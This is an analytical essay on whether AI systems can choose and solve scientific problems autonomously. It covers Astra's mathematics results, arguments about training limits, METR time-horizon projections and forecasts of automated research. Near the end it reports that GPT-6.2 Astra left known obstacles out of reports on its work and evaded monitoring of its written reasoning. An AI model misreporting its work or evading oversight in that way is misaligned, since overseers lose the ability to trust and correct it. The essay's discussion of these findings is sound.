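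In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten selected results from Astra. OpenAI initially said that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them.

Lean can't detect missing citations, because a proof is equally valid whether or not it cites anyone. Someone who knows the field has to read the proof to find them. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, noticed that the October manuscripts he had looked at had better citations.

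Osamu Fujino of Kyoto University was the most frequently cited researcher in those manuscripts, with 120 citations in 37 papers, according to an analysis reported by Toyo Keizai. He didn't choose the problems for OpenAI or check the model's answers, so his name wouldn't come up under any of the six questions. But the model may not have found those answers without his earlier work.

People also do much of the work that makes a result useful. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that humans prepared the August manuscripts with the model. When nobody does this work, readers have to do it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October papers AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

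Meta took a more conventional approach. ETV Bharat reports that mathematicians wrote six papers solving five open problems with help from the company's Muse Spark model, which they used through an ordinary chat window. The mathematicians are co-authors, so readers know who is responsible for the choice of problem, the citations and any errors. It is less clear how much of the mathematics came from the model.

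Some mathematicians object to the companies' reasons for choosing problems. OpenAI's staff began the Navier–Stokes effort to evaluate a new model. Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement that treating mathematical problems as benchmarks harms mathematics and its community. A company that wants to test a model needs a famous, difficult problem, while a mathematician may prefer a less famous one because the answer would explain more.

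The table shows who made each decision. Much of it relies on the companies' own accounts, as marked in the first column. OpenAI's research intern and Anthropic's index have no rows because they describe a large body of work rather than a particular discovery.

| Case | Problem | Measure of success | Representation | Methods | Selection of results | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | Erdős posed most of the problems; Bloom selected them | Researchers required a formal proof or disproof | People and AI wrote the Lean statements | System | None, because Epoch AI reported every result | Proof-checking program |
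| Navier–Stokes (company account) | OpenAI's staff | Clay Mathematics Institute | Clay Institute's statement; AI wrote the Lean version | Agents, with steering by staff | OpenAI | Lean for one proof; mathematicians for the paper |
| 722 manuscripts (company account) | Undisclosed; possibly the model in some cases | A proof, in most cases | Undisclosed | Model, usually after one instruction | OpenAI | Lean for about 42% of main results; mathematicians are still reading |
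| Two unpublished NeurIPS papers | Original authors | Original authors' judgement | Authors stated the questions; agents wrote the code | Agents | Kirgis and colleagues reported both cases | Original authors, who rejected both results |
| Co-Scientist on antibiotic resistance (company account) | Penadés | Agreement with his team's result | Penadés's description in English | Co-Scientist proposed hypotheses; people did the experiments | Google DeepMind | Penadés's team |
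| Co-Scientist on liver fibrosis (company account) | Peltz | Effect on human liver cells | Existing drugs | Co-Scientist and Peltz each picked drugs | Google DeepMind | Laboratory tests |
| Robin (developers' account) | FutureHouse chose the disease | Robin proposed the laboratory test | English and data-analysis code | Robin planned and analysed; people ran the experiments | FutureHouse | FutureHouse, in cultured cells |
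| Enzyme system (company account, disputed) | Copenhagen group, by its own account | Unclear | Unclear | Disputed | Anthropic | Unclear |

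## Whether the limits come from present training methods

In most of the reported discoveries, people chose the problem and decided what would count as success. They may hand over these decisions as models improve, or the way developers train the models may prevent it. Bisht and colleagues take the more pessimistic view. They think that agents built on language models are useful partners for scientists but can't do autonomous research in the natural sciences, and that larger models with better tools won't change this. They don't claim that AI scientists are impossible, only that developers would have to build them differently. Their main argument has four steps:

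1. The scientific record leaves out much of the practical know-how of laboratory work and most failed experiments.
2. A model trained on that record absorbs the consensus of each field, and later training on human preferences narrows its ideas further.
3. Scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and critics, can only choose among ideas that the model already produces.
4. Larger models and better scaffolding will therefore not lead to autonomous discovery.

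They exempt mathematics, where checks are fast. Yet the first two steps of their argument apply there too, since published mathematics leaves out failed attempts and the models that solved Erdős's problems had learned from published work. So a gap in the record isn't enough to prevent discovery if a system can quickly find out that it is wrong. The argument depends heavily on how slow and unreliable the checks are in other sciences. Zitnik and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. They write that each test in biomedicine is slow, costly and only partly informative, so AI scientists have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback.

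### What the scientific record leaves out

People who make solid electrolytes for batteries learn which published recipes leave impurities, which conductivity readings come from the shape of the sample, and which materials several groups have tried and dropped. They rarely publish any of this. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that nobody can put such tacit knowledge fully into words. An experienced researcher may recognise that a curve is suspicious without being able to explain why.

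The builders of expert systems met this problem in the 1980s. They worked with specialists to turn their knowledge into rules, which was slow partly because the specialists often couldn't explain their own judgements. King thinks language models can now remove this bottleneck by translating the scientific literature into formal statements. But they can translate only knowledge that somebody has written down, so his solution doesn't solve the problem that Bisht and colleagues describe.

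The evidence about the missing failures is better. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on one laboratory's unpublished records of failed syntheses. The model predicted the conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds better than experienced chemists did.

Another study they cite, by Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues in 2022, suggests that adding successes wouldn't have the same effect. The researchers trained models to predict the outcomes of four types of reaction, using 37,000 to 190,000 published examples of each. Their average error was at least 15%, compared with about 5% for models trained on experiments that had systematically varied the conditions. When the researchers gave a training set the same surplus of successes as the published literature, the correlation between predicted and actual results fell from 0.78 to 0.49.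 Adding a few thousand varied examples substantially improved the predictions.

How much a model gains from failures also depends on how many successes it has to learn from. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Toniato and colleagues, who started with a model trained on 396,145 reactions from US patents. It correctly predicted 52.9% of reactions of the type they were studying. Training it on 22 successes of that type raised this to 54.9%, which they didn't count as an improvement. Training it on those 22 successes together with 748 failures raised it to 58.6%. But when they had 220 successes, ordinary training on the successes alone worked better than the method that used failures. A computer had generated the failures, so a model can apparently learn from failures that never happened in a laboratory.

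Automated laboratories can record what people leave out, as A-Lab did with its failed recipes. A robot's program also has to specify the speeds and times that published methods often omit.

This reply challenges the first step of the argument. It succeeds for failures, because journals and scientists created that gap through their publishing habits, and a laboratory can fill it with data it already has. It succeeds only partly for tacit knowledge, because a machine records only what its builders gave it sensors to detect. A chemist may notice a powder clumping when no instrument is measuring that. Bisht and colleagues suggest that experienced researchers could annotate videos of laboratory work, although they admit that this would be expensive and hard to standardise.

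### Keeping an anomaly or discarding it

Bisht and colleagues conclude that a model trained mainly on successes can't learn when to abandon a hypothesis. They cite a 2025 study by Ding and Li, in which language models in simulated discovery tasks could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them drop an earlier hypothesis. The conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because models also train on code and bug discussions, where people often record a wrong diagnosis and the result that made them give it up.

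Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded Dan Shechtman's quasicrystal pattern because it contradicted accepted theory. Many human scientists wanted to discard it too and were hostile to the finding for several years. Shechtman received the Nobel Prize 29 years after he made it. Bisht and colleagues answer the objection that humans make such mistakes too by comparing AI with science as a whole, in which critics and replication eventually correct mistakes. Consulting more models is unlikely to provide the same correction, since different models tend to propose similar hypotheses.

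A sensible system in 1982 would have kept rating the theory as probably right while saving the pattern for further tests. Suppose it had put the odds at 1,000 to 1 that the pattern was an artefact, perhaps from several ordinary crystals that had grown together. Suppose also that each new, independent check gave a result ten times as likely if the crystal had a new kind of order. Three checks would have brought the odds to 100 to 1, then 10 to 1, then even, but a system that dismissed the first pattern as noise would never have run them.

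Shechtman's diffraction pattern is no use as a test today, because models have been trained on texts about quasicrystals. A fair test would need anomalies absent from the training data, along with some instrument faults, since a system that pursued every odd reading would waste its budget.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) addresses part of this question. The researchers tested agents running recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on tasks with a known answer, after editing the data so that the evidence for that answer was either missing or reversed. When the evidence was missing, the agents stated in only 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they gave the known answer anyway. They therefore pointed out the problem and withheld the answer in only about 6% of runs. When the evidence was reversed, the agents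 followed it in 61% of runs and kept the known answer in 30%.

Keeping an answer despite surprising data can be good science, as it would have been at first with Shechtman's pattern. But in most of the runs that kept the original answer, the system never mentioned that the data conflicted with it. If a system had treated Shechtman's pattern this way in 1982, it would have left no sign that there was anything to investigate.

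These results fit the claim that models rely too much on their prior beliefs, but don't explain why they do. Training that rewards expected answers and never rewards the answer "the data are inconclusive" could produce the same behaviour, even if the model's training data described thousands of failures.

### Learning beyond the written record

The second step of the argument may not hold for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. AlphaGo Zero, for example, dropped some established opening patterns in Go after learning from its own games. A model that learned from its own experiments could likewise depart from the scientific consensus.

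A model trained by reinforcement learning has to succeed often enough to learn from its successes, and it will almost never earn a reward for an idea that it almost never proposes. Developers can run vast numbers of attempts in Go or mathematics, but not in a laboratory. King also thinks that reinforcement learning is a poor match for the scientific method, because experiments can take years, use up scarce materials and give ambiguous results that can't be reduced to a single number. He thinks it is more useful for controlling robots, scheduling work and recovering from faults.

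Training may still improve how a model handles evidence, which developers can teach without a laboratory. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes reinforcement learning based on the beliefs a model states as it works. The researchers looked at moments when a model named a single answer although the evidence still allowed several. Outside one group of tasks, models without this training committed to an answer at 61% to 74% of these moments, and models with it at 7% to 56%.

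The written record doesn't permanently limit AI scientists, and some of their bad habits can be reduced by training that needs no new laboratory data. No one has yet demonstrated the harder claim, that reinforcement learning can produce new ideas in fields where each test is slow.

### Scaffolding and the underlying model

Bisht and colleagues base their claim about scaffolding on a large experiment that two of them helped to run. In that experiment, reported in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight fields. Some tasks required the agent to carry out a well-defined procedure, such as a molecular simulation. Others required it to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents to a limited sample, or to work out a hidden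 network of resistors from electrical measurements.

The researchers used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B), each with two scaffolds. They measured each model's knowledge and reasoning with separate questions, then fitted a statistical model to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained, the field and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. This doesn't mean that reasoning ability determines 41.4% of an agent's success.

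The figure for scaffolding is limited evidence about scaffolds in general, because the two tested differed mainly in how the model expressed its actions. In one, the model wrote its reasoning and commands as a single text, while in the other it issued commands in a structured format. Neither scaffold added a separate source of hypotheses or a lasting record of beliefs. Comparing three very different models in two similar scaffolds would make scaffolding seem to matter little, even if adding one of those features would make a large difference.

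The figure for reasoning ability fits poorly with Bisht and colleagues' argument. If reasoning ability best predicts success, a model that reasons better should do better science, and larger models may well reason better.

Stronger support comes from how the agents used evidence. Ríos-García and colleagues examined a sample of runs. In 68% of them, agents ignored evidence they had gathered. Agents revised a belief after a refutation in 26%, and used several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%. Stronger models gathered more evidence but reasoned in a similar way. The researchers also gave agents part of an earlier successful run. In some procedural tasks, one or two steps were enough to improve the results, but in tasks that required hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

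There are reasons to be careful with these percentages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the reasoning and was also one of the tested models, although its labels agreed closely with human experts' labels on 25 runs. The study has no comparable figures for human scientists. Ignored evidence was most common, at 82%, in the procedural tasks, where the agents did best. An agent that doesn't mention a result in its written reasoning hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

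The tested models are also out of date. The tested version of GPT-4o came out in August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Their age probably undermines the success rates as evidence for the third step. It weakens the findings about belief revision less, because the newer agents in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* had a similar weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% there with the evidence intact but still often failed to respond when the evidence changed. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them can't show how much the models have improved.

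### King's case for integration

King instead thinks that the components already work and that the main problem is integrating them. In an integrated system, neural networks would generate hypotheses, logic would check them for consistency, probability theory would track uncertainty, and robots would run the tests. If he is right, scaffolding can do far more than choose among a language model's ideas.

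Bisht and colleagues are nearly right about critics. If an idea has a one-in-a-million chance of being proposed, even a perfect critic choosing from ten proposals can make it only about ten times as likely to emerge.

Feedback along the way can make a much bigger difference. Suppose the idea takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right a quarter of the time. It has a $(1/4)^{10}$ chance, or about one in a million, of getting all ten right in one attempt. If a test confirms each correct step before the model moves on, the same model needs about four attempts per step, or 40 in total. But if each test were a month-long experiment, the 40 attempts would take more than three years.

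Ideas can also come from other components. In the Chalmers yeast study, logic programs and a regression model generated the hypotheses, rather than the language models. King's reply therefore refutes the third step as a general claim about scaffolding, but not as a claim about critics.

Much of the first two steps still holds. King himself writes that negative results disappear from the accessible record and that models trained on similar literature may reproduce the same errors. Connecting such models to a robot will let them acquire the missing knowledge only slowly, but that may be enough if the experiments are cheap and the system retains what it has learned.

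### Simulations as training verifiers

Bisht and colleagues want developers to use scientific simulations in training, much as they use proof assistants for mathematics. A model might predict how a material will behave, and a program such as GROMACS, which simulates the motion of molecules, would calculate the result. The model would get a reward if its prediction agreed with the calculation, so it could fail thousands of times without using any chemicals. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training on data from physics simulations improved a model's performance on International Physics Olympiad problems.

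A simulator can teach a model only the physics that its programmers put into it, and the model may learn to exploit the simulator's errors. But developers could also use this limit by giving the model a textbook theory and a simulated world that violates it in some way. Since they would know where the theory failed, they could reward the model for noticing the anomaly and penalise it for being misled by simulated instrument faults.

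To test whether training with simulations works, researchers could give two copies of a model the same amount of extra training, one with simulations and one without. If the simulations help, the copy trained with them should make better predictions about real experiments and be better at finding cases where the simulator is wrong. Better scores on simulated problems alone wouldn't show that the training had taught it anything about nature.

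### A lasting record of beliefs

A language model can keep notes, but they don't update automatically when the evidence behind them turns out to be wrong. The agents in Kosmos, an AI scientist from 2025, share a structured record, which its developers credit with keeping 200 agent runs coherent. Bisht and colleagues think an AI scientist needs a more capable record, one that holds a probability for every hypothesis, links hypotheses that depend on one another, and accepts new hypotheses when an anomaly appears. The system would use this record to choose the experiment expected to yield the most information.

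The links matter when evidence fails. Suppose a system is 90% sure that a conductivity measurement is sound. If it is sound, the material has a 95% chance of being a good conductor, and if it isn't, the chance is 20%. The overall probability is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.875$$

If a later test lowers confidence in the measurement to 30%, the probability that the material is a good conductor falls to

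$$0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.425$$

The system could then lower its confidence in every conclusion that relied on the material. If it had written only "good conductor" in a notebook, it might never have corrected the entry.

King wants a similar record that preserves disagreements and negative results instead of replacing them with a single current answer. Zitnik and colleagues describe a more modest arrangement in which AI keeps a record linking each result to its hypothesis and scientists choose the experiments.

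*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) compares an agent that plans its research with one that follows a protocol for recording hypotheses, evidence and changes of belief. The planning agent used 83% of its steps for tests and none for updating its beliefs, while the protocol took the other agent through the full cycle from hypothesis to evidence to updated belief. This is further evidence that scaffolding can change how an agent reasons, but an agent can record a change of belief without reaching a better conclusion.

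A lasting record could carry an agent's mistaken beliefs through the rest of an investigation. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, when models had enough evidence but still answered wrongly, their stated beliefs had ruled out the true answer in 71% to 97% of cases. *EvoBelief* (2026), which tests agents that keep testable rules as beliefs, identifies another danger. An agent that repeatedly observes the same thing in the same context collects many supporting records but little independent evidence, so it will become far too confident if it counts each record as a new confirmation.

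A good test would be to run the same model on a long investigation with and without the record, and withdraw an important piece of evidence halfway through. With the record, the model should revise the conclusions that depended on that evidence, leave the others alone and get more of the final answers right. Its probabilities should also be accurate, so that about 80% of the hypotheses it rates at 80% turn out to be true. If the model updates the record but gives the same answers as before, the remedy has failed.

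### Registering AI-generated hypotheses

Public registration is meant to stop AI scientists from flooding the literature with lucky results. Suppose a system tests 1,000 hypotheses, 20 of which are true. If its tests detect 80% of the true ones and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, it will report 16 true findings and 49 false ones. Someone who sees only these 65 successes can't tell that about three quarters are wrong. If the system had to register all 1,000 hypotheses first, readers could also see the 935 that failed and would have reason to doubt the successes.

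Medical researchers already have to register clinical trials before starting them. Scientists in other fields have been slower to adopt the practice because it means extra work, but an AI scientist's software could file each entry automatically. Bisht and colleagues also want to use the register for training. It would contain the failures that journals leave out, and developers could reward models for proposing hypotheses unlike those already in it.

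Registration wouldn't make existing systems reason better, and it would be easy to abuse. A company could test its ideas in private and register only the ones that worked. It might also refuse to share its failures because they would help competitors. Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to get everyone to agree and comply.

If registration makes published results more reliable, other laboratories should be able to reproduce registered findings more often than unregistered findings from similar systems. If the register also improves training, a model trained on it should predict new experiments better than one trained on the same number of published results. Fields with few successes may be the best place to start, because Toniato and colleagues found that failures helped most there.

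## Whether open-ended autonomy is plausible within a few years

At King's level 5, a system works without human direction. The important question is whether such a system will choose and solve problems as well as a first-rate scientist by the end of 2030. The answer may differ for mathematics and computing, where software can check many results, than for laboratory science.

The case for expecting such a system has four premises:

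1. The tasks that AI can complete will keep getting longer, until they are as long as a research project.
2. A system that can complete very long tasks will also be good at choosing which tasks are worth doing.
3. Physical experiments won't hold progress back.
4. People will let such systems work without direction.

If the conclusion depends on all four, and each has an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are true, the conclusion has a 41% chance. The odds are better in mathematics, which needs no physical experiments.

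### How fast task lengths are growing

The best-known evidence that tasks are getting longer is a chart in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve, which in simplified notation is

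$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $k$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon would have to double about seven times to reach a year:

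$$\log_2 \frac{2000}{16} \approx 7$$

Recent estimates put the horizon's doubling time at about four months, though the average since 2019 is closer to seven. The horizon would reach a year after seven doublings, which take 28 months at the faster rate and 49 at the slower one. Counting from May 2026, when METR added the model to its chart, that would be September 2028 or June 2030.

A system that fails at half of its year-long projects isn't very dependable, though. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the same model's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. If that ratio holds, an 80% success rate on year-long projects needs two more doublings. That moves the dates to May 2029 and August 2031, and the later one is past the deadline.

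METR's newer study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a new set of tasks, some of them far longer than the old ones. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task lengths double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would grow from 40 hours to a working year, which is 5.6 doublings, in about 20 months, around July 2028.

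### How much the projection can be trusted

METR calls any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable on its earlier set of tasks, because the best models had solved too many of the hardest ones. Months earlier, in a progress report for February, METR (2026) had described that set as nearly saturated. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

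That interval spans almost four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months each. Other sources of error are smaller. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent horizons by up to 20% and delays the year-long horizon by little more than a month. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) changed the set of tasks, which reduced the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89 and moves the date by less than five months. Because growth is exponential, errors in the starting horizon have a limited effect on the date, so the projection would be badly wrong only if growth slowed a lot or if the tasks were a poor guide to research.

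METR's tasks differ from research in some important ways. Witkin quotes METR's own list of the differences in *Against the METR graph*. A computer has to be able to score every task, so the tasks are less open-ended and require fewer value judgements. Few require a model to use scarce resources efficiently, and few penalise mistakes. Lee adds that in real work it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well. METR's new set includes more open-ended tasks, but a person still chose each one.

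AI companies have begun to publish how often AI succeeds at their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives estimates for March and October, grouped by how long the work would take a person. The horizons in the table come from drawing a METR-style curve through each month's two success rates, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

| Month (2026) | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
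|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, but the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% values lie far outside the range OpenAI reported. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the differences between March and October may not be due to the model alone.

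Naam makes a similar criticism with more data. He estimates that AI completes 80% of real tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap is expected, because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast.

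If the real tasks AI can do were getting longer as quickly as METR's, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of five doublings, or 20 months. Naam's more damaging finding is that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This makes the later dates more believable, though a few months of data from one company can't establish a lasting slowdown.

METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It also found no major obstacle to further progress in the next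 12 months, though it has little confidence in that finding.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps researchers and seldom makes fully autonomous contributions. So even if METR is right, the faster progress is still mostly under human direction. It would bring longer horizons sooner, but it doesn't show that human direction has become unnecessary.

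### From completing tasks to choosing them

Long tasks involve many choices. A mathematician who spends a year on a conjecture has to decide which lemmas to try and when to give up on a method. A model that made these choices badly would never finish, so success at year-long tasks would be evidence of some judgement about which sub-questions to pursue.

But a fixed goal provides a standard for each of those choices. A lemma, for example, is useful if it helps prove the conjecture. Someone looking for a new conjecture has no such standard and has to predict what other mathematicians will find illuminating or what later work will need.

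Kinniment and colleagues tested something close to this by asking models to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. Designing an evaluation has a lot in common with choosing a research problem, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, the researchers considered none of the models' evaluations useful. They presumably reject many of their colleagues' proposals too, but they do accept some. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

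The same report that extended the time horizon to a working week also found that models were poor at this kind of judgement. Judgement may still improve along with the time horizon, a few years behind it, but for now a long horizon is a bad predictor of good judgement.

OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. They attributed all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to people. Their answers were more mixed for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Researchers who work on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, described developing ideas in conversation with the coding agent Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea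 but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea to people.

The best sign so far that AI is moving from carrying out ideas to having them comes from the recollections of a few employees of the company that sells the product. The AI's ideas all served a goal that people had set, which was to build a better model. OpenAI's staff think they are still better than AI at choosing promising directions, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), though one of them doubted that this advantage would last long.

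The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. That share may understate the agents' role in planning, because choosing a direction takes far fewer words than writing the code to pursue it.

Another METR experiment tested models' ideas for reaching a fixed goal. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models tried to improve on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that fail. Each model could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

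METR then worked out each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which AI and people get the same improvement for the same money. The highest was about $3,300, above which paying people was cheaper. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could be integrated but that many weren't very original. Stronger models have come out since, so the dollar figures are probably now too low. The pattern is still informative because, even with a clear measure of success, the models seem to have run out of good ideas before using up their budgets.

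Training may explain why judgement lags. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer soon after the attempt. If it takes five years to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing, a model that starts choosing directions now will get its first reliable reward in late 2031. Developers could train models on old decisions whose results are known, but a model may have already read about the results. Success is also usually measured by citations, which reflect popularity as well as importance.

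The weakest part of the case is therefore the assumption that an AI that can complete longer tasks will also ask good questions. Nobody has ruled out such a link, and the reports about GPT-6.2 Astra are a reason to take it seriously, but a longer time horizon doesn't by itself make an AI better at asking questions.

### How long a test takes

A mathematician can often learn within minutes that an idea has failed, whereas a medical researcher may wait years. The table compares four kinds of test. The costs are only rough orders of magnitude, and the last column assumes that each test starts only after the previous result is known.

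| Test | Assumed time | Rough cost | Tests in a row in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a formal proof | 10 seconds | Less than a dollar | More than 12 million |
| Simulating a material with quantum mechanics | 5 hours | Dollars to hundreds of dollars | About 7,000 |
| Making and measuring a simple inorganic powder | 1 day | Tens to thousands of dollars | About 1,500 |
| Running a late-stage clinical trial | 3 years | Tens of millions of dollars | 1 |

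A laboratory can run many syntheses at once, and A-Lab averaged about 21 recipes a day. Running experiments in parallel produces more data in each round, but 1,000 parallel experiments can't replace ten in sequence if the choice of each experiment depends on the previous result.

Faster reasoning helps only with the part of a project that consists of reasoning. If a fraction $f$ of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments, and AI does the rest $s$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

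$$S = \frac{1}{f + (1-f)/s}$$

Suppose a biology project takes 12 months, eight of which are spent growing cells. If AI does the other four months of work ten times as fast, the project takes 8.4 months, which is only 1.4 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't bring it below eight months. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* likewise concludes that automated laboratories can't make cells grow or chemicals react faster. It adds that these laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields and are still at an early stage.

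Human biologists also have to wait for cells to grow, so none of this proves that an AI system can't match a first-rate biologist. The third premise is stronger than the argument requires, because a system could choose excellent problems and still take four years to solve one.

Slow experiments limit an AI scientist while it is still learning. Zitnik and colleagues want AI scientists that can reason over periods of days to months. A system that learned from slow experiments would have few chances to correct poor judgement before the end of 2030, and people would have little evidence by then that its judgement was good. If a level 5 biology system began its first independent programme in 2028, its most important results might not be in by the end of 2030.

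Simulations can shorten the wait by removing bad candidates before anyone makes them, and some empirical research, such as the online psychology study, needs no laboratory. Mathematics might also help other fields indirectly. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind calls it "an accelerated testbed for the rest of science", since methods for choosing and checking ideas could be developed there first. It is unclear whether those methods would work on noisy data.

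Computing falls somewhere between mathematics and laboratory science in how easily ideas can be tested. A faster program for sorting a list is quick to test, but a new way to train a large model may need a long and expensive training run. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important bottleneck as agents take over other work.

A first-rate autonomous laboratory scientist by 2030 is therefore unlikely, even if systems become good at choosing problems. Experiments would not cause a delay in mathematics.

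### Whether people will allow it

OpenAI describes its aim as an automated researcher that can work "under human supervision". It says in its November report that publishing these measurements doesn't mean it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without people. Anthropic's chief executive has called for the whole industry to slow down. Both companies may build systems that could work alone but decide not to let them do so.

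Safety results for one recent model give some reason for caution about open-ended autonomy. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi), summarizing OpenAI's safety report, lists GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model the company has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The model was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Both would be serious faults in an AI scientist working without supervision.

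Restrictions on one system may move the work to another. In August, OpenAI limited Astra to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing the company allotted to experiments with models of Astra's class fell by 59%, but the computing for other, weaker models rose enough to offset about 85% of the decline. A lasting rule of this kind would delay level 5 more than it would delay AI research in general.

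Open-ended autonomy would also need someone willing to fund it. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day, or about $5.75 million a year. These researchers choose the goals themselves. A funder would need a lot of confidence in an AI system's judgement to pay such sums for work on questions the system had chosen.

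Permission is easiest to get in mathematics. Anyone with access to a released model can ask it to choose its own problem, and a bad choice mainly wastes computing time and the reader's time. People running a laboratory also have to consider damaged equipment, hazardous materials and the law. So the fourth premise is probably already true of mathematics on a small scale, but it is much less likely to hold for biology or chemistry by 2030.

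### What the forecasts predict

Several forecasts seem to bear on the question, but they use different definitions. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave odds on an AI that could build its own successor, The Decoder reported. In September, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and others published a paper on the pace of AI progress, which the Brazilian magazine Exame summarised. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) about artificial general intelligence. King's survey discusses the Nobel Turing Challenge, a goal for AI in science that the biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed.

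| Source | Date or odds | What is supposed to happen | Does this include choosing the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2028 | An automated researcher advances deep learning and alignment under human supervision | Not necessarily |
| Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and others | Mid-2028, on some tentative extrapolations | AI automates research projects that take months | No |
| Clark | About 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028 | An AI builds its successor with no human involvement | Only within AI research |
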